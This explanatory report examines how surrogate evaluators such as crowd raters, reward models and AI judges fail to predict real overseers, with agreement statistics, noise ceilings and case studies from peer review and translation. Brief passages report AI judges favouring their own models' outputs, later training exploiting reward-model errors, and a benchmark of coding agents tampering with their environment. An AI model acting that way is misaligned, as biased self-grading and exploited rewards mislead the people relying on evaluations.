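# When surrogate evaluators fail to predict the judgments of real overseers

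## What is a surrogate evaluator, and what counts as its failure?

Developers use judgments of AI systems' outputs to train, test and approve those systems. The people whose judgment ultimately matters, such as doctors, customers or regulators, can seldom provide as many judgments as development needs, and their time is expensive, so developers use stand-ins.

OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, is a typical case. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare unlabeled pieces of work, some by AI models and some by human experts, and say which was better. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the team collected 1,980 for each model, nine on each of 220 tasks. So they also built an experimental grader on top of GPT-5 that makes the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. Its agreement with the professionals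 was 65.7 percent, compared with 70.8 percent between professionals. OpenAI put the grader online for anyone to use, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider it a full substitute.

The grader is a surrogate evaluator, or surrogate. A surrogate is a person, group or model whose verdicts someone uses in place of those of the people whose judgment matters. Those people are the target overseer, in this case the professionals. A verdict is any judgment an evaluator gives, whether a rating, preference, label, vote or decision. Who fills each role depends on the question. GDPval's professionals are the target for the automated grader, but one could also see them as surrogates for the clients and employers who would receive such work.

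| Surrogate | What it is | Whom it usually replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd rater | A paid worker, usually from an online platform, who judges outputs without any selection for expertise | Domain experts, users |
| AI judge | A language model with a prompt or training for scoring or comparing outputs | Domain experts, users, crowd raters |
| Simulated user | A language model that plays the user in a conversation with the system under test | Real users |
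| Synthetic respondent | A language model that answers survey questions as a described person would | An affected public |
| Mock reviewer | A person or model acting out the role of a reviewer, juror or official without the real office or stakes | Review panels, judges, jurors, regulators |

Cost explains most of these substitutions. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes crowd workers as a low-cost surrogate for a study's target population, and generative AI as a further step in the same direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found 134 studies from little more than three years that used an AI judge on clinical tasks. The paper still calls expert annotation the gold standard, but says it is slow and expensive, which limits how much anyone can evaluate.

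### Where surrogates enter AI development

Surrogate evaluators are first used in training. Lambert (2026) describes the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer teaches a language model to follow instructions. Human raters then pick the response they prefer from pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses.

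The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number. The standard way of linking those numbers to preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities. The developer adjusts the reward model until it assigns the highest possible probability to the choices the raters made. The model is then a surrogate for the raters, who are usually surrogates for the eventual users. Later training can exploit any error in the model.

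Some benchmarks also use surrogate evaluators. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval, graded by language models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a judge drawn from a panel of three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) decides each comparison, and a Bradley-Terry fit converts the wins into a rating. The firm also uses GPT-4.1 to score replies to the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench.

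Surrogate evaluators are also used to decide whether a change is ready for release. Suppose a company has rewritten the prompt of its customer support agent. It can run an A/B test, in which some real users get the new version and others the old, and count how many tickets stay resolved. Or it can rely on an AI judge's scores for a sample of replies. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, argues that the usual evidence for such a judge, its agreement with human labels on single replies, does not show which changes are safe to ship. To know that, the company needs a record of how past changes affected both the judge's scores and users' behavior. When Schultzberg tried the idea on 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of a media site's A/B tests, the relationship between the two effects was so weak that his rule for deciding which changes need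 a real test selected all of them.

Developers also rely on surrogates when they evaluate dangerous capabilities to decide whether to release a model. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, developers who use an automated grader should report whether they validated it against human graders or another automated grader, and how closely the graders agreed.

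### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which surrogate and overseer give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to misread. Take an expert who approves 90 of 100 items and a surrogate that also approves 90, but picks them without any relation to what the expert thinks. On average the counts come out like this:

| | Expert approves | Expert rejects |
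|---|---|---|
| Surrogate approves | 81 | 9 |
| Surrogate rejects | 9 | 1 |

The surrogate and the expert agree on 82 of 100 items, even though the surrogate has no information about the expert's view of any of them. A surrogate that approved everything would agree with the expert on 90.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two evaluators would reach by chance, given how often each of them uses each label:

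kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement in the example is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Kappa is also zero for the surrogate that approves everything. If the surrogate instead rejected eight of the ten items the expert rejects and two that the expert approves, agreement would rise to 96 percent and kappa to 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

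Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It can handle more than two evaluators, and on an ordered scale it can treat ratings of 2 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5. For the 100 items above, alpha is 0.005, almost the same as kappa.

Real data can look much like the invented case. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators gave summaries the same mark for form 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly every mark was a 4 or a 5, so the sample held too few bad summaries for kappa to show whether the annotators judged form differently.

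Safety tests have the same problem because violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports that kappa between Gemini 3 Flash and human annotators was 0.85 for file reading but −0.01 for tampering with the environment, which the agents hardly ever did. Because of this problem, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures, which seems sensible.

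A judge's percent agreement and its kappa are comparable only if both cover the same items. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with human verdicts. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the humans 85 percent of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can hardly explain all of it, because 85 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 when two labels are equally common. Their percentage excludes every item that the humans called a tie. The size of the gap suggests that kappa includes those items, in which case the ties account for part of the difference.

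For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the order of the scores. None of them detects a constant offset. An AI judge that marks every exam three points too low correlates perfectly with the examiner but fails students who should have passed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore also reports the average size of the deviation in points and a kappa for the pass/fail decision alone.

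Calibration error applies when a surrogate gives a probability, such as an 80 percent chance that an expert would approve. To calculate it, researchers group items by stated probability, find the gap between each group's average stated probability and the share of its items that experts approved, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a surrogate states 80 percent for 50 items, of which experts approve 30, and 40 percent for another 50, of which they approve 20. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the calibration error is 10 points.

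All these figures also depend on how well overseers agree among themselves. GDPval's grader scored 65.7 percent agreement with human raters, while the one in *MKA* (2026), another benchmark of professional tasks, matched them on 96.2 percent of its criteria. *MKA* uses concrete pass/fail criteria, on which humans agreed with each other 99.8 percent of the time. Divided by the human agreement on each benchmark, the two graders' scores become 93 and 96 percent. This calculation makes GDPval's grader look better than it is, because GDPval gives half credit when one side declares a tie and the other does not. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50 percent. The AI grader's margin above that baseline is at most three quarters of the professionals' margin.

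### Four ways to fail

A surrogate can be wrong on individual items, on the average, on the ranking of systems, or for a subgroup, and being right in one of these respects does not guarantee being right in another. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a software package that makes similar distinctions, which Meta uses to check many kinds of stand-in measurements. In two of the six applications described, every candidate measurement was rejected.

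The surrogate in the 82 percent example approves 90 percent of items, as does the expert, so it can be used to estimate the expert's approval rate. It fails on individual items, though, and would be no help to someone deciding about item 37. Errors on single items do little harm to an average as long as they cancel out.

The strict exam marker has the opposite problem, ranking every paper correctly but getting the average wrong. Darmon and colleagues point out that the sample, rather than the surrogate, can also make the average wrong. A queue of content awaiting human review holds far more flagged material than the platform as a whole, so a surrogate that does well on the queue may be quite inaccurate for the platform. In their case study of a scam classifier, the mismatch was so severe that reweighting the sample could not fully correct it.

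A surrogate can rank systems in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose the old support agent resolves 80 tickets in 100 and the new one 78. A judge that passes 90 percent of good replies and 10 percent of bad ones will pass 74 percent for the old version and 72.4 percent for the new. The gap shrinks, but the order is right. If the new agent's bad replies are more fluent and the judge passes 30 percent of them, the new version scores 76.8 percent and looks like an improvement. Schultzberg shows that this can happen whenever a judge's accuracy differs between the versions, and that testing on more tasks makes the result more precise without correcting it. GDPval suggests this could be a problem in practice. Its GPT-5 grader agreed less with the professionals when it assessed strong OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with evidence that models favor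 their own responses.

An overall score can hide a surrogate's failure on a subgroup, which may be a set of people, a language or a type of question. A surrogate that predicts 95 percent of the verdicts for nine tenths of a sample and 50 percent for the remaining tenth still scores over 90 percent overall. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three AI judges with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to refer the user to help, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

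### Predicting an overseer and being right

These failures are different from being wrong about the case itself. If a radiologist overlooks a fracture and an AI judge spots it, the judge has failed to predict the radiologist but has given the better answer. A judge that also overlooks the fracture predicts the radiologist perfectly, but the fracture is still missed.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) takes this as an argument against kappa and related statistics, because they measure consistency with another source of labels, while someone choosing a judge wants accuracy against the truth. That objection is fair where the truth can be checked, as with a mathematical answer. It has less force where the goal is to predict the overseer's verdict. A regulator's refusal keeps a product off the market even if the reasoning behind it is poor, so a company that wants to know whether its product will be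 approved has to predict what the regulator will actually decide.

The results of Norman and colleagues suggest that a judge's agreement with human preferences can be a poor guide to how well it identifies correct answers. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same kappa, 0.49 and 0.47. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness, they had 0.88 and 0.28.

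Experts will accept marks they would not have given, so their approval of a surrogate evaluator is weak evidence that it predicts their judgments. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts graded answers themselves and then reviewed the automated grading. They found 96 percent of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, although the rank correlation between the automated scores and their own was only 0.54.

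The overseer's verdict also doesn't always capture what people ultimately care about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "proxy-construct mismatch" for cases where a measurable outcome only partly reflects what it is meant to measure, as when a hospital judges its quality of care by readmissions. A surrogate can predict such a measure very well and still inherit all its flaws.

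To count a surrogate's failed predictions, we must first decide whose verdict it should predict. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of German tax law, three evaluators with a tax background agreed fully on only 3 of 20 statements, so no surrogate could have matched all of them. The AI judge's scores still followed the evaluators' average closely, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.72 over 59 statements. The judge may therefore predict the average expert well without predicting the particular person who will sign off on the tax return.

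## How far do real overseers agree with one another?

If an AI judge's scores correlate 0.6 with an expert's, that may be close to the best possible result or far from it, depending on how well a second expert would have predicted the first expert's scores.

### The noise ceiling

In classical test theory, an overseer's score Y is the sum of a component T that all overseers share and an error E that differs between overseers. The score's reliability is the proportion of its variance that comes from T. To estimate it, researchers have two overseers score the same items independently. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability of one overseer's score.

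Now take a surrogate's score X. If E is unrelated to X, it makes Y more spread out but adds nothing to the covariance of X and Y. The correlation therefore shrinks in proportion to the extra spread:

correlation of X and Y = correlation of X and T × √(reliability of Y)

The surrogate can be noisy too, as when an AI judge scores the same text differently on two runs. The same step on that side gives the attenuation formula:

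observed correlation = true correlation × √(surrogate's reliability × overseer's reliability)

Neither the true correlation nor the surrogate's reliability can exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the overseer's reliability, a limit called the noise ceiling.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers. Their average scores correlated 0.586. That figure is the reliability of one committee's average, so a surrogate's correlation with that average has a ceiling of √0.586, or 0.77. A noise-free surrogate that correlated 0.60 with one committee would have a correlation of 0.60 / 0.77 = 0.78 with the judgment the two committees share. It would predict that committee slightly better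 than the other committee did, but would still miss part of what the two have in common.

Matching a second overseer's performance is therefore easier than reaching the ceiling, and sometimes much easier. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) reports that one trained rater's fluency scores for language learners correlated 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters. A perfect model could have reached 0.99.

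Averaging the judgments of more overseers raises the ceiling on a surrogate's correlation with them, because the overseers' errors partly cancel. If one overseer has reliability R, the average of n has reliability nR / (1 + (n − 1)R). Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, studied 2,076 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health and estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. A surrogate that perfectly predicted the component reviewers share would correlate 0.58 with a single reviewer and 0.78 with the average of three.

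### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has run this kind of experiment twice, each time sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first as program chairs in 2014 and analyze it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated it on a larger scale in 2021, without telling the committees that the papers had second copies.

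| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Cohen's kappa, from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Correlation of average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the 2021 rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1 percent of papers.

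Agreement was much lower on rarer verdicts. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were chosen by both. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, again with 3 in common. The best a surrogate can do at predicting which papers a committee will flag is therefore far worse than the best it can do at predicting which ones it will accept, even though the papers and reviewers are the same.

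Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of the split papers what the other committee had written, and received responses about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48 percent of the responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and the committees did not really disagree. In 45 percent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 percent the chair sided with the other committee. Some splits arose because one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

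Cortes and Lawrence also fitted a model to about 6,000 reviewer scores from 2014. It splits each score into a part common to all reviewers of the paper, a constant offset for harsh or lenient reviewers, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so apart from the offset, half of the variation in a typical score was one reviewer's opinion. This implies a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviewers and 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75 between averages of three. Cortes and Lawrence apply the 0.50 to committees and find it close to the 0.55 they observed, but the right comparison is the figure for averages, which is well above 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee apparently shared something that the other committee did not, perhaps because they had discussed the paper. If so, a ceiling based on agreement within one panel will be too high.

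### What discussion does to agreement

Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, filmed mock grant review panels because real NIH review meetings are confidential. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers into four panels and gave them overlapping selections from 25 real cancer research applications. Before each panel met, three of its members scored each application from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half and scored those applications again.

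Agreement within panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.09 before discussion to 0.67 after it, while agreement between panels fell from 0.23 to −0.05. Part of the rise comes from procedure, since the other panel members normally score within the range that the three assigned reviewers announce. Among the assigned reviewers alone, alpha reached 0.55. The fall between panels is less certain because only 12 applications were discussed in more than one panel.

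Panels that initially agree on an application can end up giving it different scores. Two panels gave one application the same average score, 3.0, before they met (lower is better). In one panel, the three reviewers later announced a 4 each. The chair remarked that 4 was a very good score given the serious concerns they had raised, and all three changed to 5. That panel's final score was 50, on a scale from 10 to 90, and the other's was 30.

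All 25 applications had eventually won funding, some only after revision, and this affects how much agreement the study could find. In 2018 the group reported no agreement at all among individual reviewers of these applications. Hamilton (2018) presented the result for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Erosheva and colleagues reply that reliability has to be low when every application is good, because the applications differ little in quality. In their own NIH sample, the estimated reliability of a single reviewer dropped from 0.34 to zero when they kept only the top two thirds of applications. Some of that drop occurs because they ranked the applications by the same scores they used to estimate reliability. Still, the ceiling is clearly higher for a surrogate that screens out weak proposals than for one that chooses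 among finalists.

Close scores do not prove reliability. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) examined reviews from four Norwegian research funders. The funder whose reviewers differed least in points also had the lowest single-review reliability, 0.18, because most of its applications received similar scores. The same caution applies to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found very high agreement on European Union research grants and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it.

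### Noise and differing standards

Experts may disagree because their judgments fluctuate or because they apply different standards. Suppose six of ten doctors approve a treatment plan. The six may belong to a school of practice that always approves the plan, and the other four to one that always rejects it. Or all ten may be undecided, each approving it on six days out of ten. In the first case, a surrogate that is given the doctor's identity could predict every vote. In the second, no surrogate can correctly predict more than 60 percent of individual votes on average.

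Repeat judgments can distinguish these cases. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) collected repeat scores from experts who had scored patent-based business proposals about three months earlier. Of these scores, 37.5 percent were the same and the rest had moved by one point. This is weak evidence, because the paper does not give the number of scores and the percentages would fit as few as eight. It does suggest that some of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts scoring differently on different days.

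Other evidence suggests that individual reviewers have stable standards. According to Hamilton, the 2018 analysis of the NIH panels found that each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but each did it differently. These differences seem to go beyond general harshness. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the Norwegian data for each reviewer's leniency or strictness, disagreement fell by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement depended on the application or on how a particular reviewer responded to it. Specialists disagreed roughly 15 percent more than other reviewers, possibly because they notice more issues on which informed people differ.

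In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues tried to predict nine experts individually with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Without adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 34 percent of the time and another's 2 percent of the time. Fine-tuning it on a few of the second expert's scores raised the 2 percent to 29. This expert seems to have a personal standard that a surrogate can learn, although the model may have learned little more than which scores the expert uses most. The experts' descriptions of their own criteria helped little. Adding them to a different adaptation method, which had already used the experts' backgrounds, lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts may be unable to put their standards into words, or they may have rationalized their scores, since they described their criteria in a questionnaire after scoring.

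If disagreement between overseers is mostly noise, it makes sense for a surrogate to predict the average of many overseers' scores, and each additional overseer makes that average more predictable. If overseers disagree because they apply different standards, the average may be a score that none of them would give, such as a 5 when one group gives 2 and the other gives 8. A developer then needs a surrogate for each group, or one that predicts how the scores will split.

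The attenuation formula treats an expert's settled convictions as error, so its ceiling applies only to surrogates that predict what overseers share. A surrogate that has learned one expert's convictions can exceed that ceiling when predicting that expert's judgments. Separating real ambiguity from mistakes requires further assumptions, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) finds that the estimated human ceiling changes substantially with the choice of method.

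The right target also depends on who makes the decision. A lawyer preparing for a hearing needs to predict one judge, including that judge's habits. A majority is easier to predict than its members when their errors are independent: if each of three reviewers reaches the usual verdict 70 percent of the time, their majority reaches it 78 percent of the time. A panel's decision after deliberation may differ from the average of its members' initial views, and a surrogate trained on scores from before the meeting has no information about the discussion. Even unanimous decisions can be hard to predict. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees were each unanimous on 24 papers but reached opposite decisions. Giving the same cases to separate panels would directly measure the ceiling for panel decisions, but Hesselberg and colleagues consider this too expensive and difficult for most funders.

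### Does disagreement excuse a poor surrogate?

Lin and colleagues argue that when experts differ in stable and meaningful ways, a model that fails to match one of them is not necessarily weak. This is fair, and a surrogate that already predicts everything overseers' judgments have in common cannot improve on that part. Many surrogates, however, are still far from that limit.

In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model predicted people's ratings of how safe places looked in images. Single ratings were very noisy, with a reliability of only 0.14. Because of this noise, the highest correlation any model could reach with the average of about seven ratings per image was 0.74. The model's correlation was 0.26, and the raters' noise does not explain that gap.

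Noise also cannot explain systematic errors. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 disagreed on 203 papers but accepted almost the same number, 206 and 195, so their inconsistency would not explain why a surrogate accepted 400. Lin and colleagues report that their model, even after adaptation, matched the experts' scores for innovativeness only 4 percent of the time, which they link to the outside knowledge and value judgments that this criterion requires. But random guessing would match 20 percent of the time on a five-point scale and 10 percent on a ten-point scale, regardless of how the experts scored. Noise in the experts' scores can reduce a surrogate's match rate to that level but not consistently below it, so the model was probably using the wrong part of the scale.

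A surrogate can miss nearly everything that a group of overseers agrees on. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Depending on the criterion, the judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts, but 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowd raters. The crowd raters were fairly consistent with one another. A single rater's scores correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four, and the highest correlation any evaluator could be expected to reach with the average of all five was about 0.91. The experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the AI judge did.

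That does not make the crowd's verdict the right target. Narayanan found that the crowd ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that summarized it, so they were of little use for comparing systems. Correcting for noise would not have revealed this, because both panels were reliable. Cortes and Lawrence illustrate the same point with two imaginary committees that accept papers according to their number of references. The committees' decisions would be consistent, and a surrogate could predict them perfectly by counting references.

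## Do crowd raters and AI judges reach the verdicts of domain experts?

In machine translation, crowd raters and experts have ranked the same systems very differently. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems, and in 2020 some of its ratings came from crowd workers, who scored each segment of text from 0 to 100. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate ten entries in each of two language pairs. Two or three of the entries in each pair were human translations.

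The translators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An MQM rater highlights each error, assigns it to a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks it as major, minor or neutral. A formula, rather than the rater, then calculates the overall score, and lower scores are better. Most major errors add 5 points and most minor ones add 1. A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, a purely subjective objection adds nothing, and a segment too garbled to analyze scores 25. For example, a segment with one major mistranslation and two minor cases of awkward phrasing scores 7.

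WMT's crowd put a human translation last of nine Chinese-to-English entries. The professionals put it first of the nine. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals rate the segments on a simple scale from 0 to 6. The published rankings give these Kendall correlations with the MQM ranking:

| Evaluation | English to German | Chinese to English |
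|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Professionals using a simple scale reproduced the MQM ranking almost exactly. Crowd workers using the same scale came close in one language pair but failed in the other, so expertise seems to have mattered more than error marking, at least for ranking systems. On individual segments, the two professional evaluations correlated only about 0.5. The comparison favors the professionals because three of them rated each segment, compared with one crowd worker. The crowd workers also rated nearly everything highly. Their average scores for the English-to-German entries ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

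WMT's own ranking had other weaknesses. The Chinese-to-English crowd workers didn't see the Chinese source text. They compared each translation with an English reference translation, which can penalize a correct translation for using different words. The English-to-German raters were researchers and translators, not crowd workers, but they provided fewer than one rating for every two segments and rated different documents for different systems. The low correlations in the first row therefore result partly from how WMT collected the ratings.

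Freitag and colleagues also found that many automatic metrics predicted the professionals' ratings better than WMT's human ratings did. Among machine translations alone, the metrics' average Kendall correlation with MQM was 0.64 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English, compared with 0.33 and 0.29 for the WMT ratings of the same systems. When the human translations were included, the metrics' averages dropped to 0.12 and 0.16 because the metrics failed to reflect the professionals' preference for the human translations.

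### Translation evaluation today

WMT now relies on professional annotators. In the 2025 competition, they used MQM for two language pairs and Error Span Annotation (ESA) for the others, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). An ESA annotator marks errors as major or minor, without categorizing them, and then gives a score from 0 to 100. Automatic metrics had ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in all but one language pair, but the human annotators placed it considerably lower. For the 2026 competition, WMT planned to have people evaluate every submission except obviously bad ones, instead of letting metrics eliminate the weaker systems (WMT, 2026).

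Even these annotators may miss most of what experts find. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three groups on English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 competition:

| Annotators | Method | Median time per segment | Errors per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT's annotators | ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
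| 13 professional translators | A more detailed method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house evaluators were not required to have a translation degree, yet they found five times as many errors as WMT's annotators. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the method, though time could explain much of the difference.

The additional errors changed the order of the systems less than one might expect. On average scores for the eight entries, the rankings by WMT's annotators and by the in-house evaluators both have a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the experts' ranking. The main problem with WMT's scores was that they were too close together. Statistical tests could not separate seven of the eight entries, whereas the experts' scores fell into seven distinct groups. (Most of the team works at Yandex, whose own system was among the eight, but it finished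 fourth or fifth with every group.)

AI judges have a similar difficulty with small errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured how much two annotators' error marks overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs of human annotators scored 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. When four language models were compared with the humans, the scores were 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors but only 0.12 to 0.17 for minor ones. The difficulty with minor errors matters more as translation improves, because the best systems increasingly differ only in those errors.

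None of the four was a leading model in 2026, and two ran with reasoning switched off. A better-designed judge can do better, and the strongest evaluator in *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found errors about as well as experts, at roughly a twentieth of their cost. Experts also miss errors, and a model can help them find more. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), professional translators revised existing error marks, some of them from automatic systems. According to Almaghout and colleagues, revising automatic marks revealed missed errors and improved the annotations at no extra cost.

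### Crowds, experts and models on the same material

Experts agree on many judgments of empathy, even though there is no reference to check them against, as there is with a translation and its original. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected annotations of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered the same questions, 21 in all across four sets of conversations. One question was how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

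Kumar and colleagues report weighted kappa, which treats a near miss on a rating scale as partial agreement. The median over the 21 questions was 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The first figure compares individual experts with each other, while the other two use the median of all three experts, which is easier to predict. Gemini had therefore probably not quite reached the experts' level, and the crowd did much worse despite the easier comparison.

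Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48 percent of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought the supporter had validated the other person's emotions or shown understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in this way. In one conversation the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. Only one of the four crowd workers agreed. The other three thought, respectively, that it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more, and showed understanding.

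The 48 percent partly reflects the number of crowd workers, since each additional worker raises the chance of at least one such reading. But averaging did not close the gap, and neither did an hour of training for the workers who annotated one of the four sets. Gemini also had trouble with dismissive replies. Its kappa with the experts on that question was 0.17, barely above the crowd's 0.12, while pairs of experts reached 0.35 to 0.51. A company that chose Gemini for its median kappa of 0.60 would have a judge that is poor at detecting dismissive replies, one of the failures the company most needs to catch.

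*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found a pattern similar to that in Narayanan's comparison of news summaries, where an AI judge predicted experts far better than it predicted a crowd. For factual consistency, the crowd's median rating had an alpha of −0.35 with expert ratings, while Gemma 3's had an alpha of 0.65. Two AI judges agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on three of four criteria. On the fourth, fluency, both judges and the crowd had negative alphas with the experts. The judges scored fluency much lower than the experts did, which lowers alpha even if they rank the summaries in the same order.

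Other studies compare AI judges only with crowd raters. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for instance by asking clarifying questions or leaving major decisions to the user. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies, and 468 crowd workers assessed 900 of them, with about five workers per reply. Agreement (alpha) was 0.583 between o3 and the workers' average score, and 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the others.

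So o3 predicted the crowd's judgments better than a typical crowd worker did, which is a weak standard. No domain experts took part, so the result does not show whether o3 would assess support for learning, for example, as a teacher would. Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with o3 when they looked at its disagreements with the workers, and they suggest recruiting professional educators for future work.

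Recruiting experts through a crowd platform may not be enough. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people and more than 40 language model configurations classified uses of "they" on Reddit as plural, generic ("any expert worth their salt") or referring to one specific person. Hartmann, a linguist, set the correct answers after checking his labels against a colleague's (kappa = 0.83).

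| Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers who declared expertise in English language | 68.5% |
| Crowd workers without declared expertise | 69.0% |
| Local linguistics students | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-declared experts | 86.2% |
| Best model, Kimi K3 with web search | 94.5% |
| Best individual, a student | 95.7% |

Crowd workers' declared expertise made almost no difference. Hartmann attributes this to the platform's category, skills in "English language," which did not clearly mean linguistics. The students' advantage is uncertain because there were only seven of them and their difference from the crowd workers was not statistically significant. Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. Still, Hartmann chose the students for their results in linguistics classes, which are better evidence of expertise than a skill declared on a profile.

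### AI judges against specialists

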